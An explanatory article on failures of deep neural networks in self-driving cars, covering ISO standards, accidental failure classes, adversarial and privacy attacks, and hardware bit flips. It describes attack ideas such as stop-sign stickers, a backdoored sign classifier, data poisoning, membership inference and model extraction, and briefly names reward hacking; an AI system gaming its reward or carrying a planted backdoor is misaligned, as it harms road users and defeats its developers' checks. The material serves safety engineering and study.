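# How deep-learning systems fail in self-driving cars and other safety-critical uses: the main failure classes beyond adversarial inputs

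## The driving system, and what fault, error and failure mean

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples, with few rules written by hand. Such networks now drive cars, read medical scans and assist operators in control rooms, and a wrong output in any of these uses can injure someone. Attackers can cause wrong outputs, but a network can also do harm without an attacker. A chip may corrupt a number, a programmer may make a mistake, a rule that seemed sensible may prove dangerous on the road, low sun may blind the camera, or something may happen that nobody planned for. Self-driving cars are useful for studying these accidental failures because engineers have published detailed designs and regulators investigate crashes.

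The network is a long series of simple calculations. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, which feeds the next layer of units. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network's outputs come close to the labels. The weights normally stay fixed while the car is on the road. For each camera frame, the computer starts again from the pixel values and calculates the activations layer by layer to produce an output, such as a box around an object and a score for how likely the object is to be a person. A corrupted activation therefore usually affects only one frame, while a corrupted weight affects every frame until the computer reloads it.

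### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car is passing a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it. In a similar case on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026).

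*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual layout of a driving system, which two large open-source systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, share. Perception turns the raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. While the pedestrian is still behind the van, the list includes the van but no person. Once a shoulder and a leg come into view, one network marks the pixels as a person, another may find a matching cluster of lidar points, and fusion software merges the two detections into a single object with a position and a speed. Localization estimates where the car is by matching lidar measurements to a detailed stored map and combining the result with GPS. The system can then tell whether the pedestrian is in the car's lane or on the pavement.

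Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will go, often using another network that assigns probabilities to several possible paths. Planning searches for the best path and speed for the car, subject to constraints such as the distance to each predicted path and the smoothness of the ride. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

This cycle repeats many times a second. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) analyses a motorway design in which the planner receives new data every 50 milliseconds, with predictions that reach six seconds ahead. At 17 mph, a car travels almost 40 centimetres in 50 milliseconds. If perception misses the pedestrian for ten cycles, the car travels nearly four metres when it could have been braking.

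Many newer systems merge these steps into an end-to-end model, which engineers train as a whole to go from sensor data to a driving plan or directly to the controls. They do this because modules built separately may not work well together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that perception may score well on a detection measure that has little to do with good driving, and prediction may produce futures that the planner cannot use. Some end-to-end models keep more of the modular structure than others. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes one that maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command straight to an action, and others that also learn object detection or depth estimation, partly so that people can interpret what the model is doing. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end models are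 displacing modular pipelines as the industry's dominant strategy. A merged model still has to detect pedestrians and choose a speed, but it may do so in activations that engineers cannot read as a list of objects, which makes it harder to establish afterwards where things went wrong.

### A chain from fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms usually used to describe what went wrong. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. For a car, the service is its behaviour on the road. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. The cause is "adjudged or hypothesized" because somebody has to decide where to stop looking for causes. A fault can stay dormant for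 years until some input activates it.

For example, a programmer might write tracking code that sets the speed of each new object to zero, intending to fill in the measured speed a moment later, but forget to do so for objects that first appear at close range. That omission is the fault. It stays dormant as long as objects come into view far ahead, as most vehicles do. A pedestrian who steps out twelve metres from the car activates it. The error is the resulting entry in the object list, which puts the person in the right place but with a speed of zero.

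Perception fails when it passes this list on, because it has delivered incorrect service to the component that depends on it. For prediction, the wrong list is an external fault. The prediction software runs correctly and predicts that the pedestrian will stay at the edge of the lane for the next six seconds. The planner therefore does not plan to slow down, and an investigator who examined it alone would find nothing wrong with it. The driving system as a whole fails only when control follows the plan and the car drives on.

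Many errors never get that far. The next frame may overwrite the zero with the correct speed, or the pedestrian may stop of her own accord, so that the wrong value makes no difference. Redundancy can also stop an error, if for example a separate radar track shows the person moving. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which sets out the safety method behind a BMW motorway system, give an illustration of how much redundancy can buy. A camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A clean record over 1,000 encounters does not prove a sensor perfect, so the calculation uses miss probabilities of p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The vote goes wrong when two or more sensors miss, and the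 probability of that is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 90,000. To show the same by testing the finished car from the outside, engineers would need around 100,000 stops without a single miss. The numbers are illustrative, and they depend on the sensors missing independently of one another, which Werling and colleagues state as an assumption for a first analysis. The parked van is an awkward case for it. A van can hide a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar at the same moment, and then the two misses have one cause.

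### Reliable and still unsafe

The tracking mistake made the car do something its designers did not want. A car can also hurt people when every part works exactly as specified, so engineers distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability means that a system keeps performing as specified, while safety means that it is free of unreasonable risk, whatever its specification contains.

*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) supplies an example. A person drives a car from a distance over a wireless connection, and if the connection drops, the car brakes. The rule sounds cautious, and a car could carry it out perfectly every time. The driver behind, however, has no warning. The paper's simulation gave a non-negligible probability of a rear-end collision, which its authors present as a plausibility check and not as a crash rate, and they also consider the case in which one of the vehicles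 is a large truck. Better brakes or cleaner code would not help here. The fault is in the specification. (The reverse also exists: a car that refuses to leave the garage is safe and thoroughly unreliable.)

Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so a service that complies with its written specification can still be a failure, and they accept that people may dispute whether one has occurred. The Santa Monica collision is such a case. Waymo said that its system detected the child at once and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal investigators were more interested in whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" beside a school at drop-off time, HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* reports. Waymo's comparison does not settle that, because it puts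 the human driver in the same situation, presumably at the same speed, and a careful driver might have been going slower to begin with.

### How the standards divide the causes

The car industry covers these causes in several documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers malfunctions, meaning random hardware failures and systematic faults in hardware or software. Engineers who apply it start with a description of the intended function, assume that function is safe, and look for ways the car might deviate from it. Werling and colleagues point out that if the description never requires the car to slow down for potholes, hitting one at speed is not a malfunction, and nobody derives a safety requirement about potholes.

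ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with that gap. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. A triggering condition is the circumstance on the road that turns such a shortfall into dangerous behaviour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies the two terms to a scene much like the one with the van. The insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because its specification omits hidden areas where people might be. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. To fix this, engineers add hidden areas to the system's model of its surroundings, define how the car should respond to people who may be in them, and label them in the training data.

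A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attacks. The newest of the four documents is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of machine-learning components and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. Werling and colleagues observe that safety engineers shift their attention in the process from the code to the data and the tools. ISO has listed ISO 21448 for revision since October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 since February 2026.

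The line between a malfunction and an insufficiency is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they call for different measures. Avižienis and colleagues define "fault" more broadly, so that it covers a missing sentence in a specification as well as a cracked solder joint. Werling and colleagues find the separation a burden in practice. They imagine a requirement that the car detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre. No current perception system can meet it with certainty, so a procedure that requires engineers to resolve every error they find will never finish. Their method includes both broken parts and imperfect performance in one estimate of risk.

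### Who is watching, and where the car may drive

They add that the separation causes little trouble as long as a human driver is supervising. SAE International, an engineering association, ranks automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation anywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car can drive without anyone ready to step in, but only under certain conditions or in certain areas. Regulators generally use the term automated driving system (ADS) for Level 3 and above, where nobody has to supervise while the system is driving.

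The consequences of an error depend on whether a human is supervising. Werling and colleagues explain that engineers can limit a lane-keeping assistant's steering force so that the driver can always correct it, and might then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. A driverless taxi has no driver to make that correction. When Conrad and Schildbach's system loses sensor information, it hands over to the driver at automation levels up to Level 3, but from Level 4 it has to bring the car to a safe state by itself. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* forecasts that supervised end-to-end driving will spread commercially in 2026 and 2027, with the human as "safety supervisor". The safety of those cars will depend on how attentive people remain when they have little to do.

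The other limit on a driving system is its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, speed and time in which its makers designed it to work. The ODD in Conrad and Schildbach's study is a German motorway without pedestrians or bicycles, at up to 130 km/h, in temperatures from −20 °C to 50 °C and winds of less than about 74 km/h. BMW's Level 3 system works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The pedestrian behind the van falls outside both domains, but a self-driving taxi in a city will meet pedestrians like her every day. A narrow ODD saves engineers a great deal of work, but situations it excludes can still occur, such as a stranded motorist walking along the hard shoulder.

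### Five classes of accidental failure

The accidental causes fall into five classes, according to where the fault lies. ISO 26262 mainly covers hardware faults and implementation bugs, and ISO 21448 mainly covers logical errors, degraded sensing and edge cases. The classes can overlap, particularly degraded sensing and edge cases. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) tests pedestrian detection in darkness, glare, motion blur and crowds, and when vehicles partly hide pedestrians. Each of these conditions is ordinary, and glare alone is degraded sensing, but glare combined with a crouching child half hidden by a van is rare enough to count as an edge case as well.

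| Class | Definition | Example with the pedestrian and the van |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A physical defect or disturbance in a chip, memory or sensor changes what the system computes. | Radiation flips one bit in a stored weight, and the network no longer marks the pedestrian as a person. |
| Implementation bug | Code, configuration or training set-up does not do what its authors intended. | The tracking code records a walking pedestrian as standing still. |
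| Logical error | The system carries out a rule, priority or assumption as designed, and the result is unsafe. | The planner treats the hidden space behind the van as empty and passes at full speed. |
| Degraded sensing | Weather, light, dirt or changed surroundings make the sensor data poorer than, or different from, the data the system can handle. | Low sun behind the van washes out the camera image as the pedestrian appears. |
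| Edge case | The system wrongly handles a rare situation, or a rare combination of ordinary ones. | The pedestrian is carrying a large mirror that hides most of her body and reflects the road. |

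## Accidental failures compared with adversarial and privacy attacks

In most of the examples with the pedestrian and the van, an attacker could cause the failure deliberately, for instance by flipping the bit in the stored weight, exploiting the bug in the tracking code or shining a lamp into the camera. The car could behave identically either way, so its behaviour alone does not show whether a failure was an accident or an attack. Researchers distinguish the two by asking whether anyone intended the failure, where the fault entered the system, or what property the system lost.

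### Intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, sorts failures by intent. An intentional failure involves "an active adversary attempting to subvert the system", and the paper lists eleven kinds. In seven of them, the attacker alters an input (perturbation), contaminates the training data (poisoning), places a misleading object in the physical world, repurposes a network for another task, plants hidden behaviour in a model (a backdoor), tampers with a model that other people download, or exploits an ordinary bug in the supporting software. In the other four, the attacker seeks information by reconstructing private features of the training data, finding out whether a given record was in it, copying the model, or recovering a customer's data as a dishonest supplier of the model.

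Their unintentional failures come in six kinds. Two of them, reward hacking and side effects, concern systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. In reward hacking, the system earns the reward in a way its designers did not want. Side effects occur when the system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The other four are distribution shift, common corruptions such as fog or noise in an image, "natural adversarial examples" (unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong), and testing that leaves out realistic conditions.

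The six unintentional failures in this second list leave out hardware faults and implementation bugs, because Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". A weight corrupted by radiation does not give a formally correct result, and neither does tracking code that records a walking pedestrian as standing still. A bug does appear among the eleven intentional failures, as something to exploit. The five classes of accidental failure use a wider definition that includes both faults and bugs by counting any failure that no adversary sought.

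A failure counts as an attack only if someone intended to subvert the system, so a deliberate act can still lead to an accident. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the system repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian and her bicycle, that its emergency braking was disabled, and that the safety driver was inattentive. Disabling the emergency braking was deliberate, but nobody wanted the crash, so it was an accident. A failure is also accidental if a car misses a stop sign because someone pasted a concert poster over it with no thought of self-driving cars.

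However, investigators often cannot establish intent, because a car's log contains sensor data and activations but nothing about motives. Public records don't help much either. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) examines collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database, a large community-run repository. The database supports several classification schemes, including one designed for technical causes, but few contributors use them and most reports contain only core details.

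### Point of entry

The place where a fault enters is easier to observe. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024), a review of 220 articles on hardware faults, divides faults into those in the input data, the software and the hardware. Broken sensors, noise and adversarial attacks all cause faults in the input data. Software faults come mostly from bugs, and hardware faults from radiation, ageing or running a chip at too low a voltage.

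This scheme puts a fogged lens and a sticker designed to fool the network in the same group. The review can separate them only by intent, and it excludes adversarial attacks as "belonging to the security scenario".

*Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) uses both criteria. It calls a network robust if it is secure and reliable, and uses "reliability" when there is no explicit attacker. Accidental and malicious threats both appear at every stage of a network's life. A factory may produce a flawed chip by mistake, or someone there may add a small malicious circuit, known as a hardware trojan. Training data may contain random noise or noise that an attacker has tailored. Knowing where a threat enters helps engineers decide where to put a check, but not whether the check must withstand an attacker who knows about it.

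### The property lost

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses. It covers attacks but not flaws that cause failures without an adversary. It sorts attacks by the property the attacker violates. These properties include integrity, which means that the system performs as intended; availability, which means that people can get timely and reliable service from it; and privacy, which covers both the training data and the model itself.

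| Attack | What the attacker does | Property lost | Must an output be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input (evasion) | Chooses or alters an input so that the trained network misreads it | Integrity | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Inserts or changes training examples | Integrity or availability | Yes, once the network is in use |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a given record was in the training data | Privacy | No |
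| Model inversion | Reconstructs what typical training examples look like | Privacy | No |
| Model extraction | Uses the network's answers to copy it | Privacy | No |

The last column separates privacy attacks from everything else, as membership inference illustrates. Training reduces a network's loss, a measure of how far its output is from the correct label, on its training examples. An attacker can therefore submit an image, calculate the loss from the returned score, and guess that the image was in the training set if the loss is below some threshold. For example, a pedestrian detector might give a score of 0.99 to a person in a training image and 0.90 to a person in a new one. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the score, as is usual, the two values are about 0.01 and 0.11. Both answers are right, but a threshold of 0.05 separates the two images. This may not matter much for a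 street scene, but if a network was trained on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's image was in the training set could reveal their diagnosis.

Model inversion can be just as hard to notice. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a name and access to the model to reconstruct faces well enough for people to pick the right person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the method produces images resembling those in the training set but cannot directly recover the originals. In either case, the network did what its developers built it to do. In terms of fault, error and failure, the driving service stays correct, and the person harmed may be nowhere near the car.

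Privacy attacks and accidental failures need different defences. Differential privacy, the most rigorous protection for training data, limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a trained model, usually by adding noise during training. It does not help a car detect pedestrians, and it can lower a model's accuracy, so a developer who adopts it for privacy may have to accept more accidental errors.

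A privacy attack can still lead to a crash. Vassilev and colleagues note that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because someone with a copy of the network can search it for weaknesses without using the original. Attackers generally can't extract an exact copy, but a network that behaves much the same may be good enough.

The security property lost does not distinguish an adversarial input from an accident, though. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it has lost integrity whether the cause was low sun or an attacker's lamp.

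### Average harm and worst harm

The mathematics separates them better. Let *s* be a situation on the road and P(*s*) the chance of meeting it in a mile of driving. E(*s*) is 1 if the system errs in that situation and 0 if it does not, and H(*s*) is the harm that follows from an error. The accidental risk per mile is then

R_accident = Σ P(*s*) × E(*s*) × H(*s*),

summed over all situations. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, give the simpler version common in machine learning, R(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*]. This is the probability that a model *h* gives the wrong label for an input *x* whose true label is *y*, and it counts all errors as equally bad. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because nobody knows the full distribution of inputs, so engineers estimate it from a sample that the model has not trained on.

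An attacker does not have to wait for a situation to come up. If A is the set of situations that the attacker can bring about, the adversarial risk is

R_attack = max E(*s*) × H(*s*), taken over all *s* in A.

The probability P(*s*) has dropped out. A situation so rare that it adds almost nothing to the sum can still supply the maximum.

Suppose a network misreads a stop sign when a certain pattern of marks appears on it, and cars meet such a sign by chance about once every ten million miles. A developer who tests for one million miles has about a 90% chance of never seeing the error. A fleet that drives 100 million miles will make the error about ten times on average. Now suppose an attacker learns to reproduce the pattern and puts it on a sign that 200 of the fleet's cars pass every day. If every car misreads the sign and the cars pass at an even rate throughout the day, the attacker causes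 ten errors in 72 minutes.

Repairs also affect the two risks differently. If the developer retrains the network and removes nine-tenths of the patterns that cause the error, weighted by how often cars meet them, the fleet's expected accidental errors fall from ten to one per 100 million miles. An attacker who finds a usable pattern among the remaining tenth can still cause 200 errors a day. Some other errors, such as those that occur in blizzards, add a great deal to accidental risk but hardly any to adversarial risk, because no attacker can produce the conditions.

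An attacker cannot cause errors entirely at will, however. Shafique and colleagues write the two cases as formulas. If *f* is the network, *x* a clean image and EN the noise of the environment, an accidental error means that *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* + EN). An attack means that *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* + δ*x* + EN), where δ*x* is the attacker's change, kept within some small limit. EN appears in both formulas because the attacker does not control the weather. A sticker on a real road has to work at different distances and angles and in changing light, so its designer has to care about the average case too. If the sticker worked on 60% of approaches, the 200 errors a day would become 120.

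The maximum also assumes an attacker who finds the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues explain that analysts give an imagined attacker full knowledge of the network to test it against "worst-case adversaries". Actual attackers may be less thorough. One study they cite found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without mathematical optimisation. The prominent real-world cases of evasion that Vassilev and colleagues describe concern face recognition, phishing and malware, not driving. R_attack is best read as a limit on what one successful attempt could do. Comparing it with R_accident also requires knowing how often anybody will try, which can't be estimated from miles driven without an attacker.

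### Cases near the boundary

A flipped memory bit is the hardest case to classify by looking at the damage, because the corrupted weight is the same whether the cause was an accident or an attack. A particle from a cosmic ray can leave enough charge in a memory chip to turn a 0 into a 1. Rowhammer, a weakness in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs the rows beside it, can do the same. Shafique and colleagues cover Rowhammer in their chapter on reliability but call it a security vulnerability. Both descriptions are fair, since the disturbance is a physical flaw in the chip and an attacker can provoke it on purpose.

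Radiation flips bits at random, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip, and a few chosen flips can do much more damage than the same number of random ones. A safeguard that works against random flips can therefore fail against an attacker. Tesla's driving computer, which Shafique and colleagues give as an example of redundancy, has two chips so that it can tolerate a fault in one. Two chips that compare results will catch almost any random flip, because the same flip is very unlikely to occur in both at once, but they will not detect changes that an attacker makes to the weights before both chips load them.

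A car can miss or misread a stop sign because of an accident, such as snow covering the sign, or because of an attack. Someone may apply a sticker designed to exploit a weakness the network already had, which is an adversarial input. Siva Kumar and colleagues also describe an attack that took place during training, when researchers built a backdoor into a sign classifier so that it read a stop sign as a speed limit only when a special sticker was present. Wind may also knock the sign down, which Siva Kumar and colleagues, citing other researchers, present as a more realistic worry than a carefully altered image.

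A person could also remove the sign with a saw. This would be an attack on the junction, and it would endanger human drivers too. A car with a reliable stored map that marks the stop line could cope with the snow, the wind, the saw and both stickers without identifying the cause, so this part of the design works the same way whether or not the cause was deliberate.

Intent makes more difference in training data. People who label millions of images make mistakes, and Mohseni and colleagues list these noisy labels among the causes of ordinary error. A contractor's hasty staff might label children in orange raincoats as traffic cones, but their wrong labels will probably be scattered over many kinds of object and slightly reduce the network's accuracy everywhere. An attacker would concentrate the wrong labels. Siva Kumar and colleagues report an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin,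 a blood thinner, in which malicious records amounting to 8% of the data changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

Vassilev and colleagues explain that poisoning that damages the whole model usually shows up in standard accuracy measurements, while poisoning aimed at a few cases can leave those figures almost unchanged. They also cite a result that undermines the distinction between accidental and adversarial failures: without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If every child in an orange raincoat is mislabelled, an investigator cannot tell from the images alone whether the contractor was careless or malicious, and would need records of who labelled what, and when.

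Sensors can also stop working because of either an accident or a deliberate act. Low sun or a lamp can blind a camera, and a car can lose GPS in a tunnel or because somebody nearby is jamming the signal. The jammer might not be targeting the car at all, as when a van driver blocks GPS to hide his location from his employer. In all these cases, the car can notice that a signal is missing or useless and fall back on other sensors. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses a different pair of examples, a sudden downpour and a forged GPS signal. A forged signal gives the car a clear, plausible but false position, so nothing prompts it to fall back. The important distinction for the designer is therefore between a missing signal and a false one, which puts jamming in the same category as driving through a tunnel.

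### Separate or together

Lin and colleagues want to keep the two fields apart, and their best argument is that a defence against accidents may not stop an attacker. For example, Alice might send Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message's contents. If noise on the line changes the message, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match, so Bob will know. But if Eve changes the message on purpose, she can replace the checksum with a new one that matches. To stop her, Alice has to use a code that depends on a secret key.

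The same holds for a vote among sensors. Werling and colleagues' figure of one wrong vote in about 90,000 encounters assumes that the camera, lidar and radar miss pedestrians independently. It doesn't apply to an attacker who knows how to defeat two of them at once, because that attacker can cause a wrong vote every time.

Accidental failures and attacks also require different evidence. A large, representative sample of driving helps estimate how often accidental failures occur, and more miles narrow the estimate. Resistance to attacks has to be tested by people trying hard to break the system. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long record of defences that looked sound until stronger attacks appeared, including 13 that one group of researchers got past by tailoring attacks to each one.

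A company's duties may also differ between accidents and attacks. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety rules should emphasize testing before release, while security rules should emphasize cybersecurity standards and incident response. The car industry already has separate standards for safety and security. After an accident, full and prompt disclosure helps other developers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists the disclosure process among the failures in a 2023 incident in San Francisco, when a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. After an attack, however, the same openness might help others repeat it, so a developer may have good reason to tell the authorities and fix the fleet before publishing details.

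People who would treat the groups together reply that one weakness often serves both. Shafique and colleagues trace errors in fog or altered light to a network's failure to generalise, and they point out that inputs near the boundary between two categories are the vulnerable ones. A small push moves such an input across, whether it comes from the weather or from an attacker. Ordinary bugs work in the same way. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, collected 3,049 vulnerabilities from five widely used open-source projects for deep learning and computer vision. Their search terms included division by zero, numbers too large for the memory set aside for them, and missing checks on data. An odd but innocent input could set off many of these, and a programmer who fixes one protects against both. (The collection does not show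 that an attacker could exploit all 3,049. It includes 443 officially catalogued vulnerabilities, and the rest come from changes to the code that the researchers judged relevant.)

A stronger reason to treat accidents and attacks together is that attackers can exploit safety measures. For example, the remotely driven car brakes when its wireless connection drops. Accidental drops happen occasionally and carry some risk of a rear-end collision, but anyone who can jam the connection can choose when the car brakes, perhaps when a lorry is close behind. An engineer who studied only accidents would consider the hazard rare, and a security specialist who studied only the radio link might overlook the risk of a collision. Lin and colleagues accept this point. They argue for separate definitions and methods, but also for teams that consider safety and security together from the start of a design.

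Defences against attacks may not also prevent accidental failures. Mohseni and colleagues include adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images with the correct labels, among their techniques for safety. Shafique and colleagues doubt that it helps much with environmental noise, because the network may overfit to the examples it has seen. Vassilev and colleagues add that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data.

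Suppose that adversarial training completely defeats the pattern on the stop sign, but raises the fleet's accidental errors from ten to twelve per 100 million miles. If an attack would last 72 minutes and cause ten errors, the training reduces the expected number of errors only if the chance of such an attack during those miles is above 20%. If the attack would last a day and cause 200 errors, any chance above 1% is enough. The developer can measure the two extra errors by driving, but has to estimate the chance of an attack some other way.

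## Hardware faults

A driving network's weights and activations are stored as bits in hardware, and a hardware fault can change those bits even when the software runs as written. Engineers group these faults by how long they last.

A temporary fault disturbs a value once and leaves the device undamaged. Most research concerns soft errors, in which a particle flips a stored bit. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists three causes at ground level: fast neutrons from cosmic rays that hit the silicon, slow neutrons that react with boron in the chip, and alpha particles from radioactive impurities in the chip's materials. The paper quotes an estimate that a network with more than ten million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one flipped bit in a month. It also cites a per-bit flip rate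 from another source, which implies about one flip a month for ten million 32-bit weights. That is roughly ten times as many, so these estimates give only a sense of scale.

A permanent fault is lasting damage or a manufacturing defect. Tests usually model it as a bit or wire that is stuck at 0 or 1, whatever the circuit writes there. An intermittent fault comes and goes because the defect causes errors only under some conditions. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, discuss chips with "marginal" defects, which work at most settings but fail at some permitted combination of voltage, temperature and clock frequency. A car's computer with such a defect might pass every test in a cool workshop but make errors on the road in hot weather.

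Many hardware faults don't affect the result. In other cases, the hardware corrects or reports the error, or the program crashes. The remaining possibility is silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally and raises no alarm, but its result is wrong. A program crash at 70 mph is dangerous, but a safety monitor can detect it and stop the car, whereas silent data corruption leaves the planner working with a wrong number.

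### Which bit flips

A common number format, 32-bit floating point, uses one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If *s* is the sign bit, *E* is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out, and *f* is the fraction (at least 0 and less than 1), the value is

(−1)^*s* × (1 + *f*) × 2^(*E* − 127).

The weight 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so *s* = 0, *f* = 0 and *E* = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, *E* becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Most other flips do far less:

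| Bit that flips | New value of the weight 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, in effect zero |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

Nearly all weights in a trained network are, like this one, close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0 and the next few are almost always 1. Flipping the top bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, while flipping one of the next few shrinks it. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) flipped single bits in the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Flips of the top exponent bit caused 99.8% of the silent misclassifications. For flips in activations, whose values vary more, the figure was 96%. They saw no misclassifications from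 flips in the fraction bits.

Smaller number formats limit the damage. In 16-bit floating point, which has five exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so no flip can move it outside that range.

### How a network masks or spreads an error

The network's later operations determine whether a wrong number reaches the output. ReLU, a very common activation function, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a fault turns an activation into −10³⁰, ReLU removes nearly all of the error, but +10³⁰ passes through. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, also lets large positive errors through. If the largest value in a patch is 5, a fault that changes a neighbouring 3 to 0 has no effect, but one that changes it to 10³⁰ makes max pooling pass on 10³⁰ instead of 5.

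Convolution layers then spread the error, because each activation feeds many sums. A single huge value can contaminate part of every feature map (the grid of activations that one filter produces) in the next layer. Many networks normalize activations, which means rescaling them to a standard range, but they use a mean and spread fixed during training. A value of 10³⁰ divided by a spread of 4 is still huge. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of normalization failed to stop the spikes. A layer that calculates the mean and spread afresh from each input shrinks the spike but also squeezes all the other values towards zero, so the network loses the information in them.

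Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, attribute the general pattern to the fact that most of these operations are monotone, meaning that as the input grows, the output either never falls or never rises. A larger initial error therefore tends to produce a larger error in the output. Small errors tend to fall within the inexactness that a network tolerates anyway.

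The effect of a hardware fault also depends on the type of output. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so if "person" scores 4.1 and "background" scores 1.3, an error of 2 in either score doesn't change the result. A numerical output such as distance has no such margin. If the network estimates that the car ahead is 24 metres away when it is 22 metres away, the planner receives 24. Chen and colleagues show a steering network whose output jumped from 156.58° to −46.47° after one fault.

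### Ghosts and missing objects

Object detectors can fail in more ways than classifiers because they report a list of objects. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on street scenes and everyday photographs. They injected random single-bit flips and counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of false or missed objects changed without any infinite or undefined value appearing in the calculation. Flips in activations corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in weights corrupted 1.5% to 4.2%. One random flip in 32 (3.1%) hits the top exponent bit, so the rates for weights are roughly as expected.

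On KITTI, a set of street scenes, when a bit flip in a weight corrupted YOLOv3's output, the detector reported an average of 59 extra false objects, which covered 81% of the picture, and lost 22% of the objects it had correctly detected. Faster R-CNN gained no false objects but lost 30% of the real ones. A car relying on such detections may brake hard for nothing or fail to brake for a pedestrian.

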